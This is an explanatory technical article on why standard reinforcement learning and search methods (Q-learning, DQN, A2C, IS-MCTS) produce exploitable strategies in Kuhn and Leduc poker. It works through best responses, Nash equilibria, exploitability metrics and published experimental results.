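# Why standard reinforcement learning and search can produce highly exploitable strategies in imperfect-information games

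## Hidden information, best responses and exploitability

A game has imperfect information when some player has to act without seeing everything that matters. Poker players hold private cards, and bidders in a sealed auction do not see each other's bids. In chess and Go, by contrast, both players see the whole board.

Strong chess and Go programs rely on two techniques, reinforcement learning and tree search. In reinforcement learning, a program plays many games, receives a reward at the end of each (a win, a loss, some number of chips), and shifts its behaviour towards the actions that earned more. Very often it trains by self-play, against a current or past copy of itself, so it needs no human teacher. Tree search happens during the game. The program tries out sequences of moves and replies from the current position, estimates how good the resulting positions are, and uses those estimates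 to choose its next move.

*Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2021) traces the use of learning and search from Arthur Samuel's checkers program of the 1950s to AlphaZero, a single algorithm that mastered chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi but could not play poker. The paper reports that standard learning and search methods can produce strategies that lose heavily to a well-prepared opponent, even in poker games small enough for a computer to analyse completely. However, *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) argues that one common family of learning methods does well in these games when properly tuned. Judging between these claims requires precise definitions of "well-prepared opponent" and "lose heavily", which game theory provides.

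### Rock-paper-scissors and the basic terms

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a win scores +1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. A player who always plays rock does well against people who favour scissors but loses every round to someone who always plays paper. A player who picks each move with probability one third averages zero against anybody, because any move the opponent makes is equally likely to win, lose or tie.

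Rock-paper-scissors can be treated as a game of hidden information even though it has no cards. *OpenSpiel* (Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues, 2019), the paper behind a widely used software library of games and algorithms, does this by having the players move in turn. The first player writes a move on a piece of paper and lays it face down, and the second player then chooses without looking. At that moment the game is in one of three true positions (rock, paper or scissors on the table), and the second player cannot tell which. An *information state* is everything a player has observed so far, and so it groups together all the true positions that fit those observations. The second player's information state contains three positions, while every information state in chess contains only one.

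A *policy*, or strategy, is a rule that assigns a probability to each available action in each information state. It is *deterministic* if it gives one action probability 1 in every information state, as with "always rock", and *mixed* otherwise. A policy depends on the information state, not the true position, because players cannot act on information they cannot see.

A *best response* is a policy that earns the most against one fixed opponent policy. In rock-paper-scissors, the best response to "always rock" is "always paper". A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of policies, each of which is a best response to the other, so neither player can gain by changing policy alone. Two rock-paper-scissors players are in equilibrium if both choose each move with equal probability, but not if both always play rock, since either could gain by switching to paper.

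Rock-paper-scissors is a two-player *zero-sum* game, meaning that whatever one player wins, the other loses. John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem for such games in 1928. It says that if both players choose the policy with the best worst case, the amount the first player can guarantee to win equals the amount to which the second can limit the first player's winnings. This amount is the *game value*, which is 0 in rock-paper-scissors but can differ from 0 in games that favor one player. Schmid's doctoral thesis, *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021), proves that in two-player zero-sum games the policies with the best worst case are exactly those that appear in Nash equilibria. If there are several equilibria, a player can use their policy from any of them and keep the same guarantee.

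All of this still holds when information is hidden, but an optimal policy may now have to randomize. Games like chess always have a deterministic optimal policy, whereas in rock-paper-scissors every deterministic policy has a worst-case score of −1, the lowest possible.

### Kuhn poker and Leduc poker

Researchers usually test methods for hidden information on two toy versions of poker.

Kuhn devised the smaller game around 1950 in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*. The deck has three cards: a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts one chip into the pot (the ante) and receives one card, and the third card stays hidden. The first player either checks, which means staying in without betting, or bets one more chip. After a bet, the second player either folds and gives up the pot, or calls by matching the chip. After a check, the second player either checks too or bets one chip, and the first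 player must fold or call that bet. If nobody folds, the higher card wins. The winner gains two chips if a bet was called and one chip otherwise.

The game has six possible deals and five possible betting sequences for each, making thirty plays in all. A player's information state consists of their private card and the bets so far. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts twelve information states at which a player must act, six for each player.

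Kuhn solved the game by hand. The second player has only one optimal policy. With a king, they always bet or call. With a queen, they check if possible and call a bet one third of the time. With a jack, they fold to a bet, and after a check they bet one third of the time as a bluff. The first player has a family of optimal policies, one for each value of α between 0 and 1/3. They bet a jack with probability α and a king with probability 3α. They check a queen, and if the second player bets, they call with probability α + 1/3. The game's value to the first player is −1/18 of a chip per hand, which Kuhn attributes to having to act first.

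Whether players need to randomize depends on the payoffs as well as the hidden cards. Kuhn also varied the size of the bet, and when it is twice the ante, the game has value 0 and a solution in which neither player randomizes or bluffs.

The larger test game is Leduc poker, or Leduc hold'em, which Southey, Bowling and colleagues (2012) built in *Bayes' Bluff* to keep the strategic character of Texas hold'em at a manageable size. The deck has six cards, three ranks in two suits. Each player antes one chip and receives one private card. After a round of betting, the dealer turns up one public card, and a second round of betting follows. Each bet or raise is two chips in the first round and four in the second, and each round allows at most two of them. A private card that matches the public card makes a pair and wins. Otherwise the higher rank wins. *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving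 in Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) specifies that players with the same rank split the pot.

A player can lose up to 13 chips in a hand of Leduc (one ante, two bets of two and two bets of four) but only 2 in Kuhn, so losses of the same size are not directly comparable between the two games. Schmid counts 9,487 true positions and 1,398 information states in Leduc. Limit Texas hold'em, a real poker game with fixed bet sizes, has about 3 × 10¹⁴ information states.

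### How to compute a best response

Suppose the opponent's policy is known in full. The best response then comes out of two passes over the game.

The first pass runs forward from the deal and gives each true position a weight. The weight is the probability of the cards multiplied by the probabilities of the opponent's actions leading to that position. Hidden cards with which the opponent would often have played this way get a large weight, and cards with which the opponent would never have done so get zero.

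The second pass works backwards from the ends of the game, where the payoffs are known. Where chance or the opponent acts, it averages the values of the positions that follow. Where the responding player acts, it adds up each action's weighted values over all the positions in the information state and selects the action with the highest total. The player must take the same action at every position in that information state. Southey and colleagues use a more general form of this procedure for an opponent whose policy is uncertain.

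Chess does not require the forward pass because, as Schmid points out, the best reply from a given position depends only on what the opponent will do later. In poker, the best reply also depends on what the opponent would have done earlier with each possible hand, since that is the only evidence about the hidden card.

Kuhn poker is small enough to do the sum on paper. Take a first player who always bets the king, always checks the queen, and bluffs with the jack half the time. If the second player bets after a check, this player folds the jack and calls with the queen half the time. None of that looks foolish. Here is the second player's best response, with values in chips:

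| Second player's information state | First player's likely card | Value of checking or folding | Value of betting or calling | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack, after a bet | King | −1 | −2 | Fold |
| Queen, after a bet | Jack 1/3, king 2/3 | −1 | −2/3 | Call |
| King, after a bet | Jack | −1 | +2 | Call |
| Jack, after a check | Queen | −1 | −1/2 | Bet |
| Queen, after a check | Jack | +1 | +1 | Either |
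| King, after a check | Jack 1/3, queen 2/3 | +1 | +4/3 | Bet |

The second row is an example of this weighting. Before any betting, a player with the queen faces a jack or a king with equal chance. The opponent always bets with a king and bets half the time with a jack, so after a bet the king is twice as likely as the jack. Calling wins 2 chips a third of the time and loses 2 chips two thirds of the time, for an average of −2/3, which is a smaller loss than the certain −1 from folding.

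Averaged over the six deals, this best response earns the second player 1/6 of a chip per hand, compared with 1/18 at equilibrium. So the first player's reasonable-looking habits cost an extra 1/9 of a chip per hand against an opponent who has worked them out.

The same arithmetic explains the fractions in Kuhn's solution. Let the first player bluff by betting the jack with probability α, and bet the king with probability γ. When the second player holds the queen and faces a bet, calling is better than folding if the first player bluffs often enough that 3α is greater than γ, and folding is better if 3α is less than γ. Kuhn's solution sets γ to exactly 3α, so the second player does equally well by calling or folding. The player in the table bluffs with probability 1/2, whereas the solution allows 1/3.

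In Kuhn poker, the second player acts only once in a hand. The first player may act twice, so calculating their best response starts with the later decision, whether to call or fold after checking and facing a bet. The value of that decision then forms part of the value of checking. Larger games require repeating this step many times.

A best response never needs to mix actions, because if two actions tie for best, either will do. A best response to one opponent is also usually a bad policy against others. For example, always playing paper beats an opponent who always plays rock, but loses every round to one who always plays scissors.

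If the opponent's policy is fixed, the opponent behaves like part of the environment, and the game becomes an ordinary single-agent problem. Researchers can therefore train a learning program to find an approximate best response when the game is too large to compute an exact one.

### Exploitability, NashConv and milli big blinds

*Exploitability* measures how much a best response wins. Write π for a pair of policies, π₁ for the first player and π₂ for the second, and u₁ and u₂ for the players' average winnings. Then

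expl(π) = ( max over π₁′ of u₁(π₁′, π₂) + max over π₂′ of u₂(π₁, π₂′) ) / 2

The first term is what a best response wins from the first seat against π₂, and the second is what a best response wins from the second seat against π₁. Rudolph and colleagues describe the result as the average winnings of a worst-case opponent who plays each seat half the time. At a Nash equilibrium, one term is the game value and the other is its negative, so they sum to zero even in a game that favors one seat, like Kuhn poker. In rock-paper-scissors, the average is 1 for a pair of players who always play rock. If both instead play rock half the time and split the rest evenly, the best response is still paper, which wins an average of a quarter of a point per round.

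A second measure, *NashConv*, is the sum of what the two players would gain by switching from their present policies to best responses. In a zero-sum game, their present winnings sum to zero, so NashConv is the numerator of the formula.

Some papers report NashConv and others report exploitability. *Improving Fictitious Play Reinforcement Learning with Expanding Models* (2019), for example, gives a NashConv of about 0.03 for one learning method in Kuhn poker, which corresponds to an exploitability of 0.015. A reader who compares curves from two papers without checking which measure each uses can easily be wrong by a factor of two. For this reason, *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021), an attempt to reproduce earlier results, had to convert everything to one measure.

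Units can also cause confusion. Poker researchers often report results in milli big blinds per hand (mbb/h), where the big blind is a compulsory bet in Texas hold'em. Kuhn and Leduc poker have antes instead of blinds. *Efficient Deviation Types and Learning for Hindsight Rationality in Extensive-Form Games* (2021) counts Leduc's one-chip ante as the big blind, and Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues likewise define 1 mbb/h as one thousandth of a chip per hand in both games. Losing a full ante every hand is therefore a loss of 1,000 mbb/h.

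When the over-bluffing first player from the table faces a second player who follows Kuhn's solution, best responses earn 1/6 of a chip against the first player and −1/18 against the second. These sum to a NashConv of 1/9 of a chip, or about 111 mbb/h, all of it due to the first player's strategy. The exploitability is half the NashConv, about 56 mbb/h.

### Why the worst case, and where it stops being useful

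It is fair to ask why anyone should care about an opponent who knows one's policy perfectly. Few real opponents do.

"Playing well" has no meaning until the opponent is specified. Rudolph and colleagues note that a program can directly maximize its winnings only against a given opponent or mix of opponents, and that finding the right mix may be impractical or impossible. Exploitability avoids this problem by measuring a policy against its worst-case opponent. If a policy has zero exploitability and plays both seats equally often, no opponent can do better than break even against it on average. Rudolph and colleagues also observe that in complex games, policies with low but positive exploitability tend to win reliably against the opponents they actually meet.

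Chess players instinctively assume that the opponent will find the best reply. Schmid gives the example of a player choosing between a move that wins a pawn whatever the reply and a move that wins a rook against nearly every reply but loses the queen to one of them. Under that assumption, a sensible player takes the pawn.

Equilibrium play can miss chances to profit from an opponent's mistakes. A player who mixes evenly in rock-paper-scissors breaks even on average, even against someone who plays rock every time. Southey and colleagues call equilibrium play pessimistic for this reason, and their paper is about learning an opponent's habits to profit from them.

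Exploitability is also a poor measure of general strength. Schmid compares a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play with a program that always resigns. A best response beats both every time, so they have the same exploitability, even though the first is clearly stronger. Matches between programs can't always rank them either, because A can beat B, B can beat C and C can beat A. High exploitability means that a program has a large weakness, but it doesn't measure how often opponents will find it.

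With more than two players, or with interests that partly overlap, the guarantee no longer holds. Schmid's example is two drivers who meet at a crossroads. If both stop, both get nothing. If one goes and the other stops, the one who goes gets a small reward. If both go, they crash, and both lose a great deal. It is a Nash equilibrium for the first driver to go and the second to stop, and so is the reverse. But if each driver follows the equilibrium in which he or she goes, they crash. In a two-player zero-sum game, this mismatch is harmless because strategies taken from different equilibria also form an equilibrium.

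Adding a third player brings back the same difficulty even if all the winnings sum to zero, because any two-player game can be turned into a three-player zero-sum game by adding a bystander who makes no decisions and whose payoff offsets the other players' total. Equilibrium also only rules out gains for a player who deviates alone. In a three-player game, two players may both profit by changing their play together, at the expense of the one who stuck to the equilibrium. In a three-player version of Kuhn poker, the second player can even shift winnings from one opponent to the other, without losing any of their own, while all three remain in equilibrium.

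Nash and Shapley's *A Simple Three-Person Poker Game* gives an early example of a game that does not always have a value. The game has a well-defined value when the ante is no larger than the bet or more than four times the bet, but it has none in at least two cases in between. Without a value, there is no fixed benchmark for measuring a player's losses. Schmid finds no consensus on what should replace equilibrium in such games.

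## How exploitable the four methods were in Kuhn and Leduc poker

In the supplement to their paper, Schmid and colleagues tested three standard learning methods and one standard search method. They compared these with the paper's main subject, Student of Games, a newer program that combines learning and search in a way meant for hidden information. Kuhn and Leduc poker are small enough that the reported exploitabilities are exact rather than estimated.

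### The methods and their settings

*Tabular Q-learning* keeps a table with an entry for every action in every information state. Each entry estimates how many chips the player will go on to win after taking that action. Every time the program takes the action, it moves the entry towards the result by a fraction called the step size. To play, it picks the action with the highest entry.

*DQN* (deep Q-network) replaces the table with a neural network, so a result in one information state also changes the estimates for similar ones. It stores past decisions in a "replay buffer" and trains on random samples from it.

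*A2C* (advantage actor-critic) trains an actor, which gives a probability for each action, and a critic, which estimates how much the player can expect to win from the current information state. Training raises the probability of actions that turn out better than the critic's estimate and lowers the probability of those that turn out worse. Because the actor outputs probabilities, A2C can represent a mixed policy directly.

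*Information-set Monte Carlo tree search* (IS-MCTS) involves no training. Whenever the program has to act, it simulates many ways the hand could continue, starting each simulation by drawing hidden cards at random from those that fit what the player has seen. It pools the results for all positions in an information state, so its choices do not depend on cards the player cannot see.

Schmid and colleagues ran these tests with the OpenSpiel library, using a range of settings for each method. For tabular Q-learning they varied only the step size, with five values from 0.1 to 1. For DQN they varied the learning rate, the amount of random exploration, the size of the replay buffer and the shape of the network, giving 400 possible combinations. For A2C they varied the learning rates of the actor and the critic, the shape of the networks, and the number of critic updates before each actor update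 (4, 8 or 16), giving 90 possible combinations. All the networks were small, with one or two hidden layers of 32 to 128 units.

A search chooses an action only when a player reaches a decision, so it has no stored policy whose exploitability can be measured. Schmid and colleagues therefore ran a separate search at every information state in Leduc and combined the results into one complete policy. They did this five times for each group of settings and averaged the exploitability.

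### The results, and some yardsticks

The table gives each result in mbb/h and as a share of what a best response wins against a player who acts at random. The last two rows are for comparison.

| Policy | Kuhn poker | Leduc poker |
|---|---|---|
| A2C, best agent | 52 (11%) | 78 (3%) |
| IS-MCTS, best settings | not tested | 465 (20%) |
| DQN | about 250 (55%) | about 900 (38%) |
| Tabular Q-learning | about 250 (55%) | about 1,300 (55%) |
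| Never bet, fold to every bet | 1,000 (218%) | 1,000 (42%) |
| Random play | 458 (100%) | 2,374 (100%) |

The figures for random play come from *BluffJAX* (2026), a paper on software for training programs in hidden-information games. The Kuhn figure can be checked by hand. A first player facing a random opponent can bet every time. Half the time the opponent folds and the player wins one chip. The other half, the opponent calls and the higher card wins two. The player therefore averages −1/2 of a chip with a jack, +1/2 with a queen and +3/2 with a king, or 1/2 overall. A similar calculation for the second seat gives 5/12. The average of the two seats is 11/24 of a chip, or 458 mbb/h.

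A player who never bets and folds to every bet loses at most the ante each hand, and loses exactly that against an opponent who always bets. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Bard and colleagues, 2022) therefore gives this policy an exploitability of exactly one chip in Leduc. Always folding is more exploitable than random play in Kuhn poker but much less exploitable in Leduc, where the bets are larger and a random player keeps making them with bad cards. It is also less exploitable in full-sized limit Texas hold'em, where always folding has a NashConv of 1,500 mbb/h and random play has 8,800.

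By this measure, tabular Q-learning did worse in Leduc than folding every hand, while DQN did slightly better than folding. The best search setting lost less than half as much, but the worst lost 2,861 mbb/h, more than random play.

A2C was also exploitable, but it would be misleading to group it with an agent that loses more than its ante every hand. Its exploitability in Kuhn was 52 mbb/h, close to the 56 of the pair in the previous section in which one player bluffed too often and the other played Kuhn's solution. An equilibrium player who has to act first loses 56 mbb/h in Kuhn and about 87 in Leduc, according to *A Structural Threshold in Decision Capacity Governs Collapse in Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The best A2C agents therefore lost slightly less to a best response than an equilibrium player loses by acting first.

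Tabular Q-learning had the highest exploitability in Leduc even though it has no neural network, so the approximation error of neural networks does not explain its result. Its table is also small. *A Structural Threshold* counts 288 information states in Leduc, fewer than Schmid's 1,398, because it ignores suits, which never affect who wins. Each betting round has six situations in which a player must act. With three possible ranks for the private card, that gives 18 information states in the first round. Five betting sequences lead to the second round, which again has six situations, and there are nine combinations of private and public rank, giving 270 more.

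A shortage of computing time does not convincingly explain the search result either. The best settings used 10,000 simulations per decision, while Leduc has only 9,487 true positions in total by Schmid's count. If looking at more positions were enough to fix the search's mistakes, it should have had little trouble with this game.

The learning methods and the search ran separately, so the results do not cover programs like AlphaZero, which guides its search with a trained network. Relative to random play, A2C and DQN did better in Leduc than in the smaller Kuhn poker, and tabular Q-learning did about the same in both. But two toy games are too few to show how exploitability changes with game size, or to predict it in Texas hold'em.

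### An A2C agent as exploitable as random play

A second experiment with A2C gave very different results. In an earlier version of *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) trained A2C agents for 100,000 games of Leduc and of Liar's Dice, using OpenSpiel's default settings. In Liar's Dice, each player secretly rolls a die. The players then take turns making higher and higher claims about how many dice show a certain number, until one of them challenges the last claim. If the claim is true, the challenger loses. Otherwise, the claimer loses.

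| Game | NashConv of A2C | NashConv of random play | Exploitability of A2C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | 4.78 | 4.74 | 2.39 chips |
| Liar's Dice | 1.58 | 1.56 | 0.79 points |

In both games, the trained agent was slightly more exploitable than an untrained player. If a win in Liar's Dice scores +1 and a loss −1, an average of 0.79 means a best response would win about nine in ten games.

The text of the 2020 version gives 4.78 and 1.58 as exploitability, but they come from a table column headed NashConv and need to be halved. Halving 4.78 gives an exploitability of 2,390 mbb/h in Leduc, about thirty times Schmid and colleagues' 78 mbb/h.

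Timbers and colleagues were building a program that learns best responses, and they used the A2C agent as an opponent to test it on. They were not trying to find out how good A2C could be, and they say they had no reason to believe the agent was strong. The 2022 version of the paper leaves the agent out. It would be unfair to cite it as the normal result of actor-critic training.

Timbers and colleagues also had the agent play 1,024 hands of Leduc against a near-equilibrium policy, computed with 1,000 iterations of CFR+. CFR+ is a version of counterfactual regret minimization, a standard way to solve poker games. The near-equilibrium player won 0.72 chips per hand, less than a third of the 2.39 that a best response would win on average. Equilibrium play is not designed to exploit a particular opponent's weaknesses, so a match against even a nearly perfect player can leave most of them undetected.

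Playing the agent against itself reveals none of these weaknesses. One copy wins whatever the other loses, so the average payoff over both seats is zero for any policy.

### What training and tuning can explain

The two A2C results contradict each other less than they seem to. Both teams used OpenSpiel, and several people worked on both papers, so the algorithm and code were probably much the same. The clearest differences are in the settings and training. Schmid and colleagues report the best agent from a search over many settings, whereas Timbers and colleagues used the default settings and stopped training after 100,000 hands.

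The 100,000 hands of practice are spread very unevenly over the game's information states. The first player holds a king in about 33,000 of them, but much more rarely makes a pair of kings after betting and facing a raise in both rounds. If both players choose at random among their legal actions, the first-round betting goes this way one time in twelve and the second-round betting one time in six. The cards fall this way one time in fifteen, which leaves about 93 hands. The pots are largest in situations like this, so the learner gets the least practice where mistakes lose the most chips.

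A2C may also change its policy slowly. Every setting in Schmid and colleagues' sweep used at least four critic updates before each actor update. This gives the critic time to improve its estimates, but the policy changes fewer times over a given number of hands.

Short training could easily leave an agent near its starting point, and an untrained network often plays more or less at random. However, Timbers and colleagues' agent might instead have learned a great deal, but mostly about how to beat its own current play, and ended up as easy to exploit as a random player. NashConv measures only how much a best response gains, so it can't be used to distinguish these cases. In the second case, training on more hands would not necessarily help. Schmid and colleagues point out that standard reinforcement learning in self-play is not guaranteed to reduce exploitability as training continues.

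Tuning also matters, and the thirty-fold gap fits what Rudolph and colleagues argue about policy-gradient methods, which include A2C. A2C may be able to do better than the 78, because Schmid and colleagues did not vary an entropy bonus, a common addition to actor-critic training that rewards the policy for staying random. This is an obvious setting to adjust in a game where a player needs to mix actions.

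However, 78 is the result of the best agent, not a typical one. The natural way to pick the best agent is to compute each candidate's exploitability, which is easy in Leduc but impossible in most games that people care about. Someone training A2C for a large game would have to choose settings by some other measure, such as match results, and could end up with an agent much further from the best. So the result shows that good settings exist, but not that a developer would find them without computing exact best responses.

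The Q-learning figures also depend on tuning, at least in part. With a fixed step size α, an entry in the table never settles down, because each new result keeps pulling it about. If the results are independent of each other and have standard deviation σ, the standard deviation of the entry levels off at

σ × √( α / (2 − α) )

The smallest step size in the sweep was 0.1, which gives about 0.23σ. If the results of an action in Leduc typically vary by, for example, 4 chips, the entry will keep fluctuating by about 0.9 chips, easily enough to rank the worse of two actions higher when their true values are close. A smaller step size, or one that shrinks during training, might well have lowered the 1,300.

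I doubt that noise is the whole explanation, though.

DQN's learning rates went down to 0.0001, which smooths out far more of the randomness, but it still ended at about 900 mbb/h in Leduc. In Kuhn poker, the table and the network both finished near 250 although they average results very differently, which suggests a shared cause.

### A newer comparison

DQN dates from 2015 and A2C from 2016, so these results may not hold for newer methods. *BluffJAX* partly addresses this by testing close relatives of both methods in the same two games, though it does not repeat the earlier experiments exactly. One is PPO (proximal policy optimization), an actor-critic method that limits how far the policy can move in each update. The other is PQN, a simplified descendant of DQN that has no replay buffer. Each trained in self-play on ten million samples, with ten separate runs from different random starting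 points.

In Kuhn poker, both PPO and PQN beat random play by a fair margin, but their exploitability tended to rise and fall during training instead of settling. Any single figure is therefore harder to interpret, since the same run can look good or bad depending on when it stops. Because of this fluctuation, the experiment also does not straightforwardly confirm the exploitability of 52 mbb/h that Schmid and colleagues report for their best A2C agent, which they describe as converging.

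Deep CFR, which uses neural networks to approximate counterfactual regret minimization, also struggled in Leduc, even though it is designed for hidden information and came close to equilibrium in Kuhn poker after 100 iterations. A poor result in Leduc therefore does not by itself show that a method is unsuited to hidden information, because a method that is sound in principle can also do poorly if it has too little training or its network's approximation is inaccurate.

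## Q-learning and DQN: why picking the highest-valued action fails

Tabular Q-learning and DQN both ended near 250 mbb/h in Kuhn poker. Both play the action with the highest estimated value, a rule that fails in poker even when every estimate is correct.

### The Q-learning update and what DQN adds

Write Q(s, a) for the estimated winnings from taking action a in information state s and then always taking the highest-valued action. After each decision, Q-learning makes this change:

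Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here α is the step size, r is any reward that arrives before the learner's next turn, and s′ is the learner's information state at that turn. If the hand ends before then, the max term is zero. The formula has no separate term for the opponent, so the opponent's actions between s and s′ count as part of the environment, like the deal of the cards.

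Suppose the first player in Kuhn poker checks a queen and then faces a bet, and the entries for this later decision are −1 for folding and −0.5 for calling. No chips have changed hands yet, so r is 0 and the target for checking the queen is the larger entry, −0.5. If the entry for checking was 0 and the step size is 0.1, it moves to −0.05. Over many hands, these updates carry the payoffs at the end of the game back to the entries for early decisions.

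A learner that always took the highest-valued action would never find out about the others. The usual solution is *ε-greedy* exploration, in which the learner takes a random action with probability ε and the highest-valued one otherwise.

DQN's network takes in a description of the information state and outputs a value for each action. Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, describe a Leduc information state with 30 numbers that record the cards and the betting. Training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the squared error

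( r + max over a′ of Q(s′, a′; θ′) − Q(s, a; θ) )²

The weights θ′ belong to a *target network*, an older copy of the main network that the program refreshes periodically (every 300 updates in Heinrich and Silver's Leduc runs). Without it, every update would also move the target. The replay buffer mixes old and new decisions so that the network does not train on a run of similar hands. Both make the estimates more stable, but DQN still picks the action with the highest estimate.

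### Why a single agent never needs to randomize

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) uses a three-cell corridor as an example. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching the right-hand cell, each attempted step succeeds 80% of the time, and each step of delay reduces the value of the reward by 10%. From the middle cell, going right is worth about 0.98, and going left once before heading right is worth about 0.79. Choosing between them with a coin toss is worth the average, about 0.88. No mixture can be worth more than the best action in it, so the agent loses nothing by always taking the highest-valued action. It can also choose its action in each cell separately, because the corridor doesn't change in response to its policy.

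A deterministic policy is still enough when an agent can't see the state but has no opponent. The agent can work with the probabilities of the possible states, and Garrido-Merchán sets out the standard result that this turns the task back into an ordinary decision problem whose states are these probabilities. The same goes for a poker player whose opponent never changes policy.

A deterministic policy can still be optimal when there is an opponent. *Zero-sum turn games using Q-learning* (Anderson, Darken and Hespanha, 2025) shows that in zero-sum games where one player moves at a time and both see the state, both players have optimal deterministic policies, and a suitable form of Q-learning can find them.

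Players need to randomize when their opponent can adapt and some information is hidden from them. In matching pennies, two players each lay down a coin without seeing the other's. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. Whichever sides they choose, the loser would do better to turn their coin over, and then the other player would want to do the same. Garrido-Merchán points out that a greedy Q-learner cannot represent the solution to this game, which is to choose each side with equal probability, and will cycle through the four combinations for as long as it trains. A flat learning curve can therefore indicate endless cycling rather than convergence.

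### Perfect action values do not contain the mixing frequencies

At an equilibrium, all the actions a player mixes between in an information state must have the same value. If one were worth more, the player could gain by choosing it more often, so the policy would not be a best response.

Kuhn poker shows how this affects a greedy player. In this example, the first player follows one of Kuhn's optimal policies, betting the jack one time in six, betting the king half the time, and calling a bet half the time after checking a queen. The second player's actions then have these exact values, in chips:

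| Second player's information state | Check or fold | Bet or call | Kuhn's solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack, after a bet | −1 | −2 | Always fold |
| Queen, after a bet | −1 | −1 | Call one third of the time |
| King, after a bet | −1 | +2 | Always call |
| Jack, after a check | −1 | −1 | Bet one third of the time |
| Queen, after a check | +1/4 | −1/8 | Always check |
| King, after a check | +1 | +14/11 | Always bet |

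The action with the higher value is the right one in four of the six information states. In the other two, the values tie, so they don't show that the second player should bluff with the jack a third of the time rather than half the time or never. A Q-learner that had learned this table perfectly would still have to break the ties, perhaps by rounding error or by the order in which the program lists the actions, and would then take the chosen action every time.

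The frequency of one third comes from the *first* player's payoffs. If the second player bluffs more often than that, the first player gains by always calling with a queen, and if less often, by always folding it. A player's mixing frequencies keep the opponent from having a profitable reply, but the player's action values measure only their own winnings against the opponent's current policy.

The frequencies can be computed from a table that stores a value for every combination of the two players' actions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes minimax-Q, an algorithm Littman proposed in 1994, which uses such a table and replaces the maximum with the mixture of actions that has the best worst case. In matching pennies, heads and tails are each worth 0 at equilibrium, but the even mix can be computed from the values of the four combinations, which are each +1 or −1.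 Minimax-Q assumes that both players know the current state, so it does not carry over directly to a game with private cards.

### Every deterministic policy in Kuhn poker

Rudolph and colleagues note that some value-based methods cannot express a mixed policy, which rules out low exploitability in many games. Kuhn poker is small enough that we can calculate how much exploitability this limitation causes.

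Hoehn, Southey and colleagues (2005), in *Effective Short-Term Opponent Exploitation in Simplified Poker*, first set aside *dominated* choices, such as folding a king, for which some alternative is at least as good in every situation. Removing them cannot make a player's worst case any worse. That leaves three open decisions for the first player and two for the second:

- j, q and k are the probabilities that the first player bets a jack, calls with a queen after checking, and bets a king.
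- b and c are the probabilities that the second player bluffs with a jack after a check and calls a bet with a queen.

Adding up the six possible deals gives the first player's average winnings u₁:

6u₁ = j(1 − 3c) + q(3b − 1) + k(c − b) − b

When b and c are both one third, the three brackets are zero, so the first player's choices don't affect u₁, which is −1/18, the value of the game. A deterministic second player has to set b and c each to 0 or 1, which gives four policies.

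| Jack after a check | Queen facing a bet | First player's best response | Second player's loss per hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never bluff | Fold | Always bet the jack, fold the queen | 1/6 |
| Never bluff | Call | Always bet the king, never the jack, fold the queen | 1/6 |
| Always bluff | Call | Never bet the jack, call with the queen | 1/6 |
| Always bluff | Fold | Bet the jack, call with the queen, check the king | 1/3 |

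The last policy loses the most because it makes two mistakes that the first player can exploit together. The second player bluffs when the first player holds a queen and will call, or holds a king and has checked as a trap. The second player also folds every queen when the first player bets with a jack. None of the four policies comes close to the average win of 1/18 that the second player can guarantee by mixing actions.

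The first player has eight deterministic policies. Three of them lose 1/6 of a chip per hand to a best response: checking every card and folding the queen to a bet, checking every card and calling with the queen, and betting only the king while calling with the queen. Two others lose 1/3, and the remaining three lose 1/2.

Exploitability is the average of the two players' losses, so no pair of deterministic strategies can get below 1/6 of a chip, or about 167 mbb/h. Of the 32 possible pairs, nine have an exploitability of 167 mbb/h, nine of 250, eleven of 333 and three of 417, for an average of about 271.

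The measured level of about 250 fits this calculation. If the first player uses one of the three best policies and the second player always bluffs with the jack and folds the queen, the pair's exploitability is exactly 250. But several other pairs also have an exploitability of 250, and runs that ended on different levels could average about 250. The match therefore doesn't show which actions the trained agents took, or that ties were the only problem.

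This limit on deterministic strategies helps explain the gap between A2C and the two value-based methods, Q-learning and DQN. Every deterministic strategy pair has an exploitability of at least 167 mbb/h. The best A2C agent reached 52 mbb/h, so it must have been mixing its actions.

The lack of mixing cannot account for all of the losses of DQN and tabular Q-learning in Leduc. The best search policy in that game, at 465 mbb/h, was also deterministic, since it took the action with the most simulations in each information state. A deterministic pair can therefore get at least that low, but DQN and tabular Q-learning both ended far above it.

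### Randomness from exploration or a softmax

Leaving Q-learning's random exploration on during play would randomize its actions, but it would apply the same ε to every decision, including those that don't call for mixing. With two actions available, an ε-greedy player takes the lower-valued one with probability ε/2. Setting ε to 2/3 would make the second player in Kuhn poker bluff with the jack and call with the queen exactly a third of the time, provided that checking and folding were the greedy choices. But the same player would also fold the king a third of the time when facing a bet.

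A *softmax* is more selective. It gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where τ is the temperature. Actions with nearly equal values get nearly equal probabilities, and much worse actions become rare. With exact equilibrium values and a very low temperature, it would split every tie in Kuhn poker evenly and play the other decisions correctly. By the formula above, the second player would then average zero against a best response and the first player would lose an average of 1/6, for an exploitability of about 83 mbb/h. That is half the exploitability of the best deterministic pair, even though the softmax mixes actions in the wrong proportions.

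However, each player's mixture changes the other's values. For a softmax player to bluff with the jack a third of the time, checking must be worth more than betting by τ × ln 2, or about 0.69τ. At equilibrium the difference is zero, so the right frequency can only arise against an opponent who is not playing an equilibrium policy, such as one who calls too often.

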